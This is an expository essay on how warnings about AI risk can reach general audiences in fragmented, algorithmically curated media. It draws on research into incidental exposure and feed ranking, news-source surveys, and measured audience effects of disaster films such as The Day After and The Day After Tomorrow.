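# Reaching General Audiences with AI Risk Information in Fragmented Media

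## How people come across information when feeds choose what they see

Communication about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) aims to tell people outside the field what AI systems might do to them and what anyone could do about it. In 1970, someone who wanted to warn the whole American public could go to three television networks and the daily papers. Today that person faces *audience fragmentation*, in which attention is spread over many outlets, platforms and creators (people or small teams with their own following on a video or social platform), so fewer people see the same thing. They also face *algorithmic curation*, in which software selects and orders what each user sees by predicting how that user will respond.

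Some warnings about AI concern harm that is already happening, such as scams with cloned voices, fake sexual images, or chatbots that encourage unhappy teenagers to hurt themselves. Others concern harms a little further ahead, such as mass unemployment or criminals using AI to break into computer networks and design pathogens. The most far-reaching warning is that people could lose control of systems more capable than they are, and that everyone could die as a result. This is an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It is no longer a fringe message. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. But the argument takes several steps to explain,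 and people who have never heard it have no reason to search for it, so most newcomers will have to come across it while doing something else.

### What broadcast television did by accident

Researchers use the term *incidental exposure* for coming across information on a subject without looking for it. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs gave the example of the cinema newsreel. People who had paid to see a film also sat through the news shown with it, and learned a little about the world.

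In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), Markus Prior argues that people pick up political information by accident when they cannot find exactly the content they want. An American home in 1970 had about half a dozen channels, and the three big networks and their affiliates took 80% of all viewing. In the early evening, three-quarters of those who had their sets on were watching network news. In Prior's account, they watched because they liked television and news was what was on at that hour, not because they were more public-spirited than their grandchildren. By 2005 the average viewer had about 100 channels, and fewer than a fifth of households watched a network newscast on an average weeknight. Roughly 60% of households watched Nixon debate Kennedy in 1960, compared with about a third for Bush and Kerry in 2004, even though the 2004 audience was large by recent standards.

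*News vs. Entertainment* (Prior, 2005) argues that people who like news get more of it than before, while people who prefer entertainment get almost none. A shrinking average audience hides this split, because it could also mean that everyone watches a bit less. Prior tested the claim on 2,358 randomly selected US residents, 1,650 of whom a polling firm interviewed again about a year later. Respondents ranked ten kinds of television programme, and Prior turned their answers into a score from 0 (news is my favourite) to 5 (I dislike news). Half the sample scored 4, meaning they neither disliked news nor put it among their top four.

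Prior then estimated how political knowledge in 2003 depended on that score, on having cable and on having the internet at home, controlling for what each person knew in 2002. For people with neither cable nor internet, each step towards entertainment changed the knowledge score by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For people with both, each step changed it by 0.03 − 0.23 − 0.22 = −0.42 points. Over the full range, that adds up to about two points, or a difference in knowledge of about 27%, compared with a 9% gap between the most and least educated.

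This is good evidence, though not from an experiment, since cable subscriptions weren't randomly assigned. When Prior repeated the analysis on national election surveys from 1996 and 2000, he replicated the effect of cable on knowledge but not the effect of the internet.

One way around the problem is to put the information in entertainment. The political scientist Matthew Baum argued that "soft news", such as talk shows that touch on public affairs, reaches viewers who would otherwise see no news. Prior replied in *Any Good News in Soft News?* that Baum had looked only at attention. Prior also measured knowledge, and found only limited evidence that people learned from soft news. Anybody who makes a thriller about AI, or persuades a comedian to talk about it, is assuming that Baum was right.

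### How a feed picks the next video

A cable subscriber still had to choose a channel. A feed takes over much of that job too.

Platforms publish only parts of their systems, but the broad design is well known. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes YouTube's design. The software first picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, using what the viewer has watched and searched for and what people with similar histories went on to watch. It won't recommend a video outside those few hundred on that visit, however good the video is.

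A second model then scores every candidate. The engineers trained it on past occasions when YouTube had shown somebody a video, and counted each click in proportion to the minutes of viewing that followed. The score therefore comes out close to

expected watch time per showing = probability of a click × expected minutes watched after a click.

YouTube later added predictions of likes and of how viewers would rate their satisfaction. TikTok uses a similar formula. According to an internal document that the New York Times described in 2021, it scores each video with a weighted sum of the predicted playing time and the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play. Clips in such a feed start automatically, so what matters is how soon viewers swipe away, not whether they click.

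Finally, the software sorts the candidates by score and applies some extra rules, such as limiting how many videos from one channel appear in a row so the feed doesn't get dull. It then fills the screen from the top.

Some invented numbers show how this ranking affects a 20-minute video about AI and extinction. For a viewer who watches a lot of technology videos, the model predicts an 8% chance of a click and nine minutes of viewing after it, so the video scores 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 minutes. For a viewer who mostly watches baking videos, it predicts a 1% chance and three minutes, a score of 0.03. A sourdough video, at 6% and five minutes, scores 0.30 with the same viewer. That is ten times the AI video's score, so the AI video appears far below the point where that viewer stops scrolling.

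A new video has no viewing record, so the platform has to show it to somebody to get one. Instagram said in April 2024 that it first shows a new clip to a small audience it expects to enjoy it, whether or not those people follow the account. It then shows the clips that did best to a somewhat larger audience, and repeats this with the best of those. A clip stops spreading when a new round of viewers responds less well to it than to whatever else the platform could have shown them.

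### Why an unfamiliar subject starts badly

The small first audience is a problem for videos about AI risk. The platform picks people it predicts will like the video, and for a talk on AI extinction these are people who already watch videos about AI. If they like it, the platform shows it to more people like them. After many such rounds, a video can have a very large number of views but have reached few people who are new to the idea. If the first audience is mixed instead, most of them may swipe away, and the platform stops showing the video before it reaches others who would have been interested.

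The software also has no record of the baker watching anything about AI, so it predicts little interest and shows nothing on the subject, which keeps the record empty. Platforms soften this effect by giving some places in the feed to videos whose appeal they are unsure of, but they do not publish how many places or for which subjects. This account is therefore inferred from the general design, and nobody outside the companies can say how often this happens to videos about AI.

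Feeds can also help communicators. No television network in 1970 would have given an unknown person ten minutes at dinner time, but a feed will show that person's video to people who follow nobody in the field, as long as each new group of viewers keeps watching. This is why channels rewrite titles and test several thumbnails for one video, and why some campaigners prefer to work with a creator their audience already watches.

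### Where people get news now

AI risk is only partly a news subject, but the best figures on exposure are for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on responses from 97,520 people in 48 markets. The surveys ran online in January and February, with quotas for age and gender, according to the trade publication Press Gazette (2026). They therefore leave out people who are not online. Each market contributes about 2,000 respondents, so averages across markets give a small country as much weight as a large one.

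On those averages, 54% of people get news through social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. The platforms lead for the first time, mostly because the other two have declined. Since 2020, television has lost 13 percentage points and news sites 12, while the platforms' share has barely moved. The share of people who get news only from social media and video networks has doubled over the same period, from 6% to 12%.

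American figures are more detailed. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), based on a survey of 5,166 US adults in late August 2026, reports that 63% get news at least sometimes from television, 59% from social media and 15% from AI chatbots. The chatbot figure is up from 9%. Television is the favourite source of 28%, down from 34% a year earlier. Pew's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) uses the same survey and finds that Facebook (40%) and YouTube (34%) are the most common regular sources of news among social media sites. X, where AI researchers hold much of their debate, stands at 10%. Pew's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) uses data from August 2025 and covers "news influencers", people with a large following who often post about news or political and social issues.

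The averages matter less than the differences between age groups:

| US adults who get news from… | All | 18–29 | 65 and over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, at least sometimes | 63% | 46% | 84% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| Social media, at least sometimes | 59% | 75% | 37% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| Facebook, regularly | 40% | 40% | 30% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| TikTok, regularly | 20% | 39% | 4% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
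| News influencers, regularly | 21% | 38% | 8% | Pew Research Center, 2025 |

In 2020, 9% of adults under 30 regularly got news on TikTok (Matsa, 2026, *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*). A campaign that runs only on TikTok will miss nearly everyone over 65, and one that runs only on television news will miss about half of adults under 30.

Incidental exposure to news has outlasted the broadcast era. The Reuters Institute found that most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons, while more than half of X and YouTube users think of those platforms as useful places to get news. Among Americans who regularly get news from influencers, 69% mostly happen to come across it, according to Pew Research Center. *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people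 say the news finds them. In 1970, everyone watching television happened upon the same news, but a feed now selects different news for each user based on what that user has liked before.

### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about fragmented media usually combine three claims: people see different things, people avoid news altogether, and algorithms are to blame. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

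People on different platforms and in different age groups see different things, as the table shows, but it is easy to overstate how much. In *The Dynamics of Audience Fragmentation* (2012), James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek used Nielsen's records of who had used 236 American television channels and websites. For every pair of outlets, they compared the number of people who used both with the number expected by chance. They found heavy overlap almost everywhere. People who used small, specialised outlets also used the large ones, and Webster and Ksiazek saw no sign that audiences had split into separate groups.

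Partisan news bubbles are less common than many people think. Daniel Muise and colleagues (2022) analysed American viewing and browsing records from 2016 to 2019, and estimated that about 17% of Americans had a politically one-sided news diet on television and about 4% had one online. Creators have not replaced journalists for most of their audience either. The Reuters Institute found that people who get news from creators use more traditional media than the average respondent, and that only 3% rely on creators alone. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, based on a December 2025 survey, found that when news breaks, 36% of US adults go first to a news organisation they prefer, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media.

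A big enough event still reaches almost everyone. In *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*, Matsa (2026) reports that 90% of 10,247 US adults surveyed between November 9 and 15 had heard the results. Prior cites a Nielsen figure that 84% of households watched the congressional returns in 1966, and considered an audience like that unheard of in the 2000s. Watching the coverage is different from having heard the result, so the two numbers do not show that nothing has changed, but they do show that a fragmented audience can still learn the same fact.

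I think most readers of these studies would have to admit that this shouldn't give much comfort to somebody with a message about AI extinction.

 

Most people who had heard the midterm results had looked for them, but nobody looks for an idea they have never encountered. People who use the same outlet may also see different items. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,022 people that found YouTube reaches 84% of US adults. Two of those adults can use it every day and never see the same video.

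The headline figure for news avoidance overstates how many people avoid news altogether. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% say they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017, but many of them follow the news and occasionally need a rest from it. Avoidance rose this year by 7 points in Denmark and 9 in Norway, and the Institute suspects that the Greenland crisis, which escalated during the survey, contributed. Danes who avoided the news for that reason already knew about the crisis. A better count of people who are hard to reach is the 25% whom the Institute classes as casual users, who have little or no interest in news and see it about once a week. These are Prior's entertainment fans, and their share has grown from 16% in 2021.

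The best evidence on feed algorithms comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, and gave a random subset of them a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content, so the usual ranking must have been reducing it. Their political knowledge and attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news and afterwards knew less about the news. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

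For AI risk, the reshare result is the most interesting because it suggests that people learn from what friends happen to pass along. The null results deserve some caution. The experiments lasted only three months, in an election season when participants could hear the same news anywhere. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the study to limit untrustworthy news, so the comparison group did not have an ordinary feed. Facebook in 2020 also showed mainly posts from friends and pages that users had chosen, whereas TikTok shows mainly posts from strangers. None of the experiments tracked a subject that most users had never heard of.

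Ranking changes what people see, but there is little evidence that it makes them ignorant or keeps them from news. The gap that Prior measured arose without ranking software, when viewers could choose among a hundred television channels.

### People who chose to watch and people who had to

Choice also makes it hard to measure a message's effect. Suppose that 60% of the people who saw a film about AI are worried about extinction, compared with 30% of those who did not. The film may have worried its viewers, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. The second explanation is an example of *self-selection*, the tendency of people already interested in a subject to choose content about it, which makes viewers differ from non-viewers even before they watch.

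The standard way to deal with self-selection is *forced exposure*. Researchers recruit a sample, show the message to a random half whether or not they would have chosen it, show the other half something unrelated, and compare the two groups' answers. Because chance decides who watches, a difference beyond sampling error comes from the message. But participants have little choice about what they see, as was the case for television viewers in 1970. The experiment measures how a clip would affect a person who sat through it, not whether that person ever would.

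A clip's effect on public opinion depends on both how many people watch it and how much it changes their views. If a clip raises concern by 10 percentage points among people who must watch it, and 3% of the public chooses to watch it, concern in the whole public rises by about 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points. This assumes that people who choose to watch respond the same way as people who must. They may respond less, because they were already worried, or more, because they pay attention. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let some participants switch from political talk shows to entertainment, as they could at home. The shows had smaller effects on participants who could switch than on those who had to watch.

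### From ten million views to new people

View counts need the same treatment because they measure plays, and the threshold for a play can be very low. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short every time it starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. In the following illustrative example, every percentage is an assumption. Suppose a video about AI extinction has 10 million views and states its main claim four minutes in. The question is how many people in the United States were new to that claim and watched long enough to hear it.

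| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the counter | | 10,000,000 views |
| Different people | 1.25 views each | 8,000,000 people |
| In the United States | 40% | 3,200,000 |
| New to the claim | 30% | 960,000 |
| Still watching after the claim | 35% | 336,000 |

The answer is about 3.4% of the number on the counter, or roughly one person for every 800 American adults.

Even this total is probably too high, because the 35% is an average over all viewers and newcomers tend to leave sooner than enthusiasts. If only 20% of newcomers watch past four minutes, the total drops to 192,000. The assumed share of newcomers matters just as much. If 35% of them stay but they make up 10% of viewers instead of 30%, the total is 112,000; if they make up 60%, it is 672,000. A channel's owner can look up which countries viewers are in and when they leave, but dashboards don't record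 whether viewers had heard the idea before, so that number has to come from asking them, ideally before they watch. Some newcomers would also have met the idea elsewhere within a few months. Subtracting them gives the *counterfactual reach*, the number of people reached who would not otherwise have met the idea. Finding out how many of those people understood the claim, or could still repeat it a week later, requires a test with a comparison group.

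## Two disaster films whose effects on the public were measured

Researchers can measure a film's effect on its audience much more easily if they question people before it comes out. They did this for two disaster films with similar titles. *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983, follows people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, which opened in cinemas in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and abruptly brings on a new ice age. Both films presented a frightening idea to people who had mostly come for entertainment, as anybody making a drama about AI would hope to do.

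### One evening in 1983

Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience of *The Day After* at about 100 million, the largest ever for a television film. The film had a rating of 46, meaning that 46% of homes with a television tuned in, and a share of 62, meaning that 62% of homes watching television at the time were watching it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives an audience of over 80 million. About 84 million American homes had a television, so roughly 39 million tuned in. An audience of 100 million would mean about 2.6 viewers per home, and 80 million would mean about 2.1. Both are plausible, and even the lower figure is a third of the population.

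Nicholas Meyer, the director, said he wanted to reach "the guy who's waiting for The Flying Nun to come on" (an old sitcom) rather than people who already agreed with him. That viewer resembles the one Prior describes in 1970, who watched the news because it was what was on. But such viewers don't account for the whole audience. Forecasts had ranged from 30 to 80 million viewers, and Overpeck credits the controversy beforehand with adding tens of millions. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped both superpowers adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives called the film propaganda, some before they had seen it.

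ABC followed the film that evening with a live discussion on its programme *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, first interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who gave the government's response. Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had been based on this view for decades. A panel that included Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and Elie Wiesel then debated the film and took audience questions.

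### More thought about nuclear war, the same opinions

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) had scores of studies of this one film to draw on. Their most consistent finding was about attention. After the broadcast, people said they spent more time thinking about nuclear war and were less likely to put it out of their minds, but this effect faded after several weeks. Fiske calls it a rise in *salience*, though the term more strictly means how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important, rather than whether the person agrees it is a problem.

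Changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found many of the changes across the whole sample. They suggest that the publicity contributed to them. A study that only compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed these changes. But a before-and-after survey also captures the effects of other events in between. On November 23 the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks in Geneva, which could have affected answers given after that date.

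People also became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. The young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. In a study by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman that Fiske describes, less-educated viewers showed the clearest increases in thinking and worrying about nuclear war. Newspapers were probably least likely to reach these people, so the result gives some support to Baum's view that entertainment can inform people who avoid the news.

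Studies found increases in worry less consistently, but those increases lasted at least a couple of weeks. The panic some commentators had predicted did not occur. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, cleared their schedules for the following day, but hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls.

Fiske cites more than a dozen reports on the film, and none found a measurable effect on what people wanted done about nuclear weapons. Their samples ranged from classroom to national, and their follow-ups from minutes to months later. Crossen and colleagues had the neatest design, with random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Little except the broadcast could have changed the answers in those few hours, although the design would miss slower effects. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change.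 The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, whose administration had worried about the film. Shultz's appearance may have contributed, but that is a guess.

Support had little room to grow, since 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze. Fiske points out that the film did not discuss policy anyway. She also says that drawing attention to an issue tends to strengthen whatever reaction a person already had. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two families, one on each side of the disarmament debate, and both came away with their earlier views confirmed.

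It is less clear whether the film left people feeling powerless. Fiske reports no change in people's belief in their own political influence or in their estimates of the likelihood of war. Schofield and Pavelchak report that both changed, and that people felt less able to make a difference. The disagreement matters because, in Fiske's review, antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could help prevent it. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film and its publicity made people think about nuclear war more but feel less confident that they could do anything about it. Schofield and Pavelchak also found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they intended to act. According to Fiske, most people who contacted antinuclear groups wanted information.

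### What Reagan took from it

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David about a month before it aired. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects that screening with his later turn towards negotiation with the Soviet Union, which historians call "Reagan's Reversal". Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, writes that the film almost surely helped hasten the end of the Cold War.

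Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". Retellings often omit his conclusion in the same entry, quoted by Mental Floss, that America must do all it can to have a deterrent and to see that there is never a nuclear war. This was already his policy. Overpeck, drawing on Reagan's memoirs, reports that Reagan sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield he had announced in March, and kept insisting on new American missiles in Europe. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

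The film could have had a slower effect on Reagan, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of other events. In September 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear first strike. Either event could have frightened a president into negotiating. The treaty that removed the new missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken over in Moscow. The documents support a modest version of the story, in which the film shook Reagan and he took it as a reason to continue his existing policy. Even if the film did change his policy, a private screening for one man is weak evidence of what a mass audience can achieve.

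### Who saw the climate film, and how they differed

*The Day After Tomorrow* had a much smaller audience in America, and people had to buy a ticket. In a retrospective essay, also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz recalls seeing the trailers and realising that the film could serve as a natural experiment. He arranged national surveys for the week before the release, three weeks after it and four months later. His paper *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports on two of them, both nationally representative. The one after the release included extra viewers of the film so that he could compare them with people who hadn't seen it.

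About 10% of the population saw the film. Among viewers, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers expected global warming to bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. Leiserowitz concludes that narrative film can have social impact "at scale".

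That is too strong. Even if the film caused the entire 11-point gap in concern, it would have raised concern in the whole public by only 0.10 × 11 = 1.1 points. And the film may not have caused the whole gap. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences, but people of the same age, income and party can differ in their interest in the climate, and the more interested ones may have been more likely to see the film.

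One of his findings is hard to explain by self-selection. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age, the two premises of the plot. People who already cared about the climate in 2004 had mostly heard about heat, so the film is the obvious source of these beliefs. Viewers seem to have learned something new from it, although part of it was wrong. *Double Impact*, a study of German cinemagoers by Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), classes the ice age as very improbable or false.

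The film also reached people who didn't see it. Leiserowitz found that *The Day After Tomorrow* generated more than ten times the news coverage of the 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body (quoted in *Third in a 5-part series*, 2015). He and Philip Solomon Hart also found that traffic to six websites about global warming showed heightened interest from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Some organisations put up their pages for the film only on release day and missed the first week of this interest.

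### More worried and less convinced

British and German researchers questioned the same people before and after the film, so differences between viewers and non-viewers could not distort their results. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached people in a Norwich cinema foyer who had just bought tickets. The filmgoers filled in a questionnaire before the film and an almost identical one on the way out. Of the 404 people who started, 301 finished.

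Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. 61% of people gave the same answer both times, about 26% became more concerned, and 12% became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, so some of the effect was a general unease about the environment. The study had no comparison group that watched something else. People who answer the same questions twice within a few hours can also guess what the researchers are looking for, which may have inflated the increase.

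The viewers sampled had much less prior interest in the subject than audiences for political communication usually do, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach new people. Nearly half were under 30, 74% had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5% mentioned an interest in films about climate or the environment.

But these viewers also came out thinking they were less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Reusswig and colleagues likewise found that 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities judged climate change less probable after the film than before it. Only about 10% of them dismissed the film as pure fiction. Around 80% thought it exaggerated a scientific kernel of truth, which may have contributed to the drop. The researchers' explanation is that people arrived expecting slow warming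 that would mostly hurt distant countries, and the film showed them sudden cold in New York. They could not tell which parts of the film to believe, so they became a little less sure about climate change as a whole. One participant in Lowe's discussion groups complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

This seems to conflict with the American survey, in which viewers were more convinced than non-viewers that climate change was real. The questions differed, and the Germans had started out very sure, so their certainty had plenty of room to fall. Still, the British and German studies are better evidence on this point because they followed individuals, whereas the American gap may partly reflect who went to see the film.

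Despite their doubts, many viewers left the cinema willing to act. In Norwich, 44% said they would do more than they already did. In Germany, 82% took the main message to be that people should try everything to avoid climate change, rather than that it was too late. When Lowe and colleagues held discussion groups a month later, the urgency had largely gone. Only 11 people came, all volunteers, who if anything should have been keener than average. One had started recycling more, which does little for the climate. Another had wanted to do something but "didn't quite know what I could do". Several thought the BBC would have ended such a film by telling viewers what to do.

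### Later films

The best evidence that a film changed behaviour concerns Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to cancel out one's emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in places within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to places farther away. The two groups had bought offsets at similar rates at other times. Jacobsen compared places rather than viewers with non-viewers, so his result depends much less on who chose to watch. He found little evidence that the new buyers bought again a year later.

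Rachel Howell's *Lights, Camera … Action?* (2011) followed people who saw *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British climate film. Their concern and motivation increased, but the increases had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. The pattern in Norwich therefore does not seem specific to one Hollywood plot.

Two Netflix films have had far larger audiences. *Don't Look Up* (2021) is a satire in which politicians and journalists ignore an approaching comet, which stands for climate change. Netflix reports about 171 million views in its first 91 days. *A House of Dynamite* (2025), about the minutes after somebody launches a nuclear missile at the United States, had about 22 million in its first three days. Views are total hours watched divided by the film's length, so neither number is a count of people. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency circulated an internal memo disputing how often interceptors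 miss in *A House of Dynamite*. The memo is evidence of official attention, as Shultz's interview was in 1983. Researchers have studied neither film nearly as much as *The Day After*, and view counts cannot substitute for that research.

Experiments on stories in general give some idea of what to expect. A meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined dozens of these experiments and found that stories moved people towards their point of view, with correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. A correlation of 0.19 is equivalent to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between people who got the story and people who didn't, which means the average person in the story group would agree with its message more than about 65% of the comparison group would. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it is based on only five studies. Most of this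 research assigns people to a story and measures them soon afterwards, so its results are more comparable to the responses collected in the Norwich foyer than to those from the same people a month later. The increase in concern measured in the foyer was about half as large as the effect on attitudes in these experiments.

### Did viewers need to know Hiroshima?

Some people who work on AI communication doubt that *The Day After* is a useful precedent. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction do badly with the public, a view they also tested with 1,063 respondents. One of their reasons is the self-reference effect, which is the tendency to remember information better when one can connect it with oneself, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They treat *The Day After* as an apparent exception. They say nuclear war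 was already part of human experience in 1983, because everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions of people could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

This is partly right, but surveys from the time do not fit it very well. Fiske reports that Americans in both 1954 and 1982 described nuclear war mostly in the abstract ("utter destruction", "nobody left"). General statements outnumbered concrete details by about two to one. People also mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human misery. The wartime bombing that Trippenbach and colleagues mention also took place in Europe and Asia, and more than half of all Americans in 1983 had been born after it. The familiar photographs had not given most people a vivid picture of nuclear war, and the film itself seems to have supplied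 more of that picture.

Trippenbach and colleagues also assume that the film changed public opinion and policy. The research supports this only in part, since the film raised attention for a few weeks but opinion about policy did not change.

*The Day After Tomorrow* is a better test of whether a film can worry people about a catastrophe they don't remember, because nobody alive had seen an ice age arrive. Concern rose in Norwich even among people who had come for the special effects. Leiserowitz thinks the images raised concern because Americans had heard about rising seas but had never watched a wave sweep through Manhattan. The test is imperfect, though, because snow and floods are familiar. Some of the British viewers also felt detached from the events on screen. Lowe and colleagues suggest that this was perhaps because the film showed American landmarks and no familiar British ones.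 If they are right, the detachment is what the self-reference effect would predict.

Familiarity with a danger may matter more for belief than for fear. Viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear weapons existed and destroyed cities, so a film could concentrate on what a nuclear attack would be like. The climate film had to introduce a new danger and make it exciting at the same time, and its viewers left more worried but less sure that the danger was real. A drama about AI takeover has a worse version of this problem, because most of its audience will already have seen many films about murderous machines and dismissed them as fiction.

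## Films about dangerous AI, from Slaughterbots to The AI Doc

For more than half a century, Hollywood has made films about machines that turn against people. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984) a military AI starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. People who want to warn the public about AI disagree about whether these films have helped them.

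Some think the films give people images to reason with. Anyone who has seen *2001* can already picture a computer that kills people to complete its mission, and can go straight to asking whether a real one might. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* makes this argument using the Terminator. Others think the films have taught people to treat the whole subject as science fiction, so researchers who talk about AI takeover sound like they are retelling a film plot.

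Some people also worry that these films frighten audiences too much. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, who was struck by how often the Terminator came up in debates about autonomous weapons. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the Terminator films.

We would expect heavy viewers of science fiction to worry less about AI than other people if films make people dismiss the danger, and more if Scharre's suspicion is right.

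### An idea most people had already met

Films may have little need to introduce audiences to the idea of dangerous AI. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* (2019), showing them eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Respondents knew the stories about automation best, followed by the one in which AI becomes more powerful than humans. A quarter thought that "AI" meant robots.

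This was more than three years before ChatGPT. The survey could not establish where people had got the idea, but few of them can have got it from research papers. People can know the plot without knowing that those who build these systems think something like it could happen, which is hard to convey in a film. Asking people whether they have "heard of" AI takeover does not distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

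### Asking about films before asking about weapons

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran an experiment on how science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They published it in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers.

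Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had movie robots in mind when asked about the weapons, while the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile than a neutral description did.

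Across the whole sample, neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

The experiment is a fair answer to the charge that campaigners scare people with a label. Carpenter had earlier found that calling the campaign for a ban the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" also did not change support for it. She thinks people fear the weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening. In *Friday Nerd Blegging* she writes that most of the science-fiction framing comes from journalists and bloggers rather than campaign groups.

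The survey is a weaker test of what films do. It randomized the order of the questions but not how many films respondents had seen, so self-selection could explain the fans' hostility to the weapons. The fans were also a small part of a sample of 1,000, so the result for them is less certain than the result for everyone. The randomized part tested the effect of being reminded of films, not of watching one. If *The Terminator* shaped how Americans think about armed robots, it did so decades earlier and for nearly everybody, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Respondents were also judging weapons that an army would choose to deploy, rather than systems that escape control.

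Other data on viewers suggest the opposite. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults for *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016) and found that those who could recall more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots. Neither study settles whether films make people dismiss the danger, because both compare people who chose different things to watch, and because people may feel differently about a helpful household robot than about an armed one.

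### Do people discount a story because it is fiction?

Experiments with other kinds of fiction suggest that people don't discount a story much for being invented. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story about a murder in a shopping mall and told some it was fact and others it was fiction. The label made little difference to how absorbed readers were or to what they believed afterwards.

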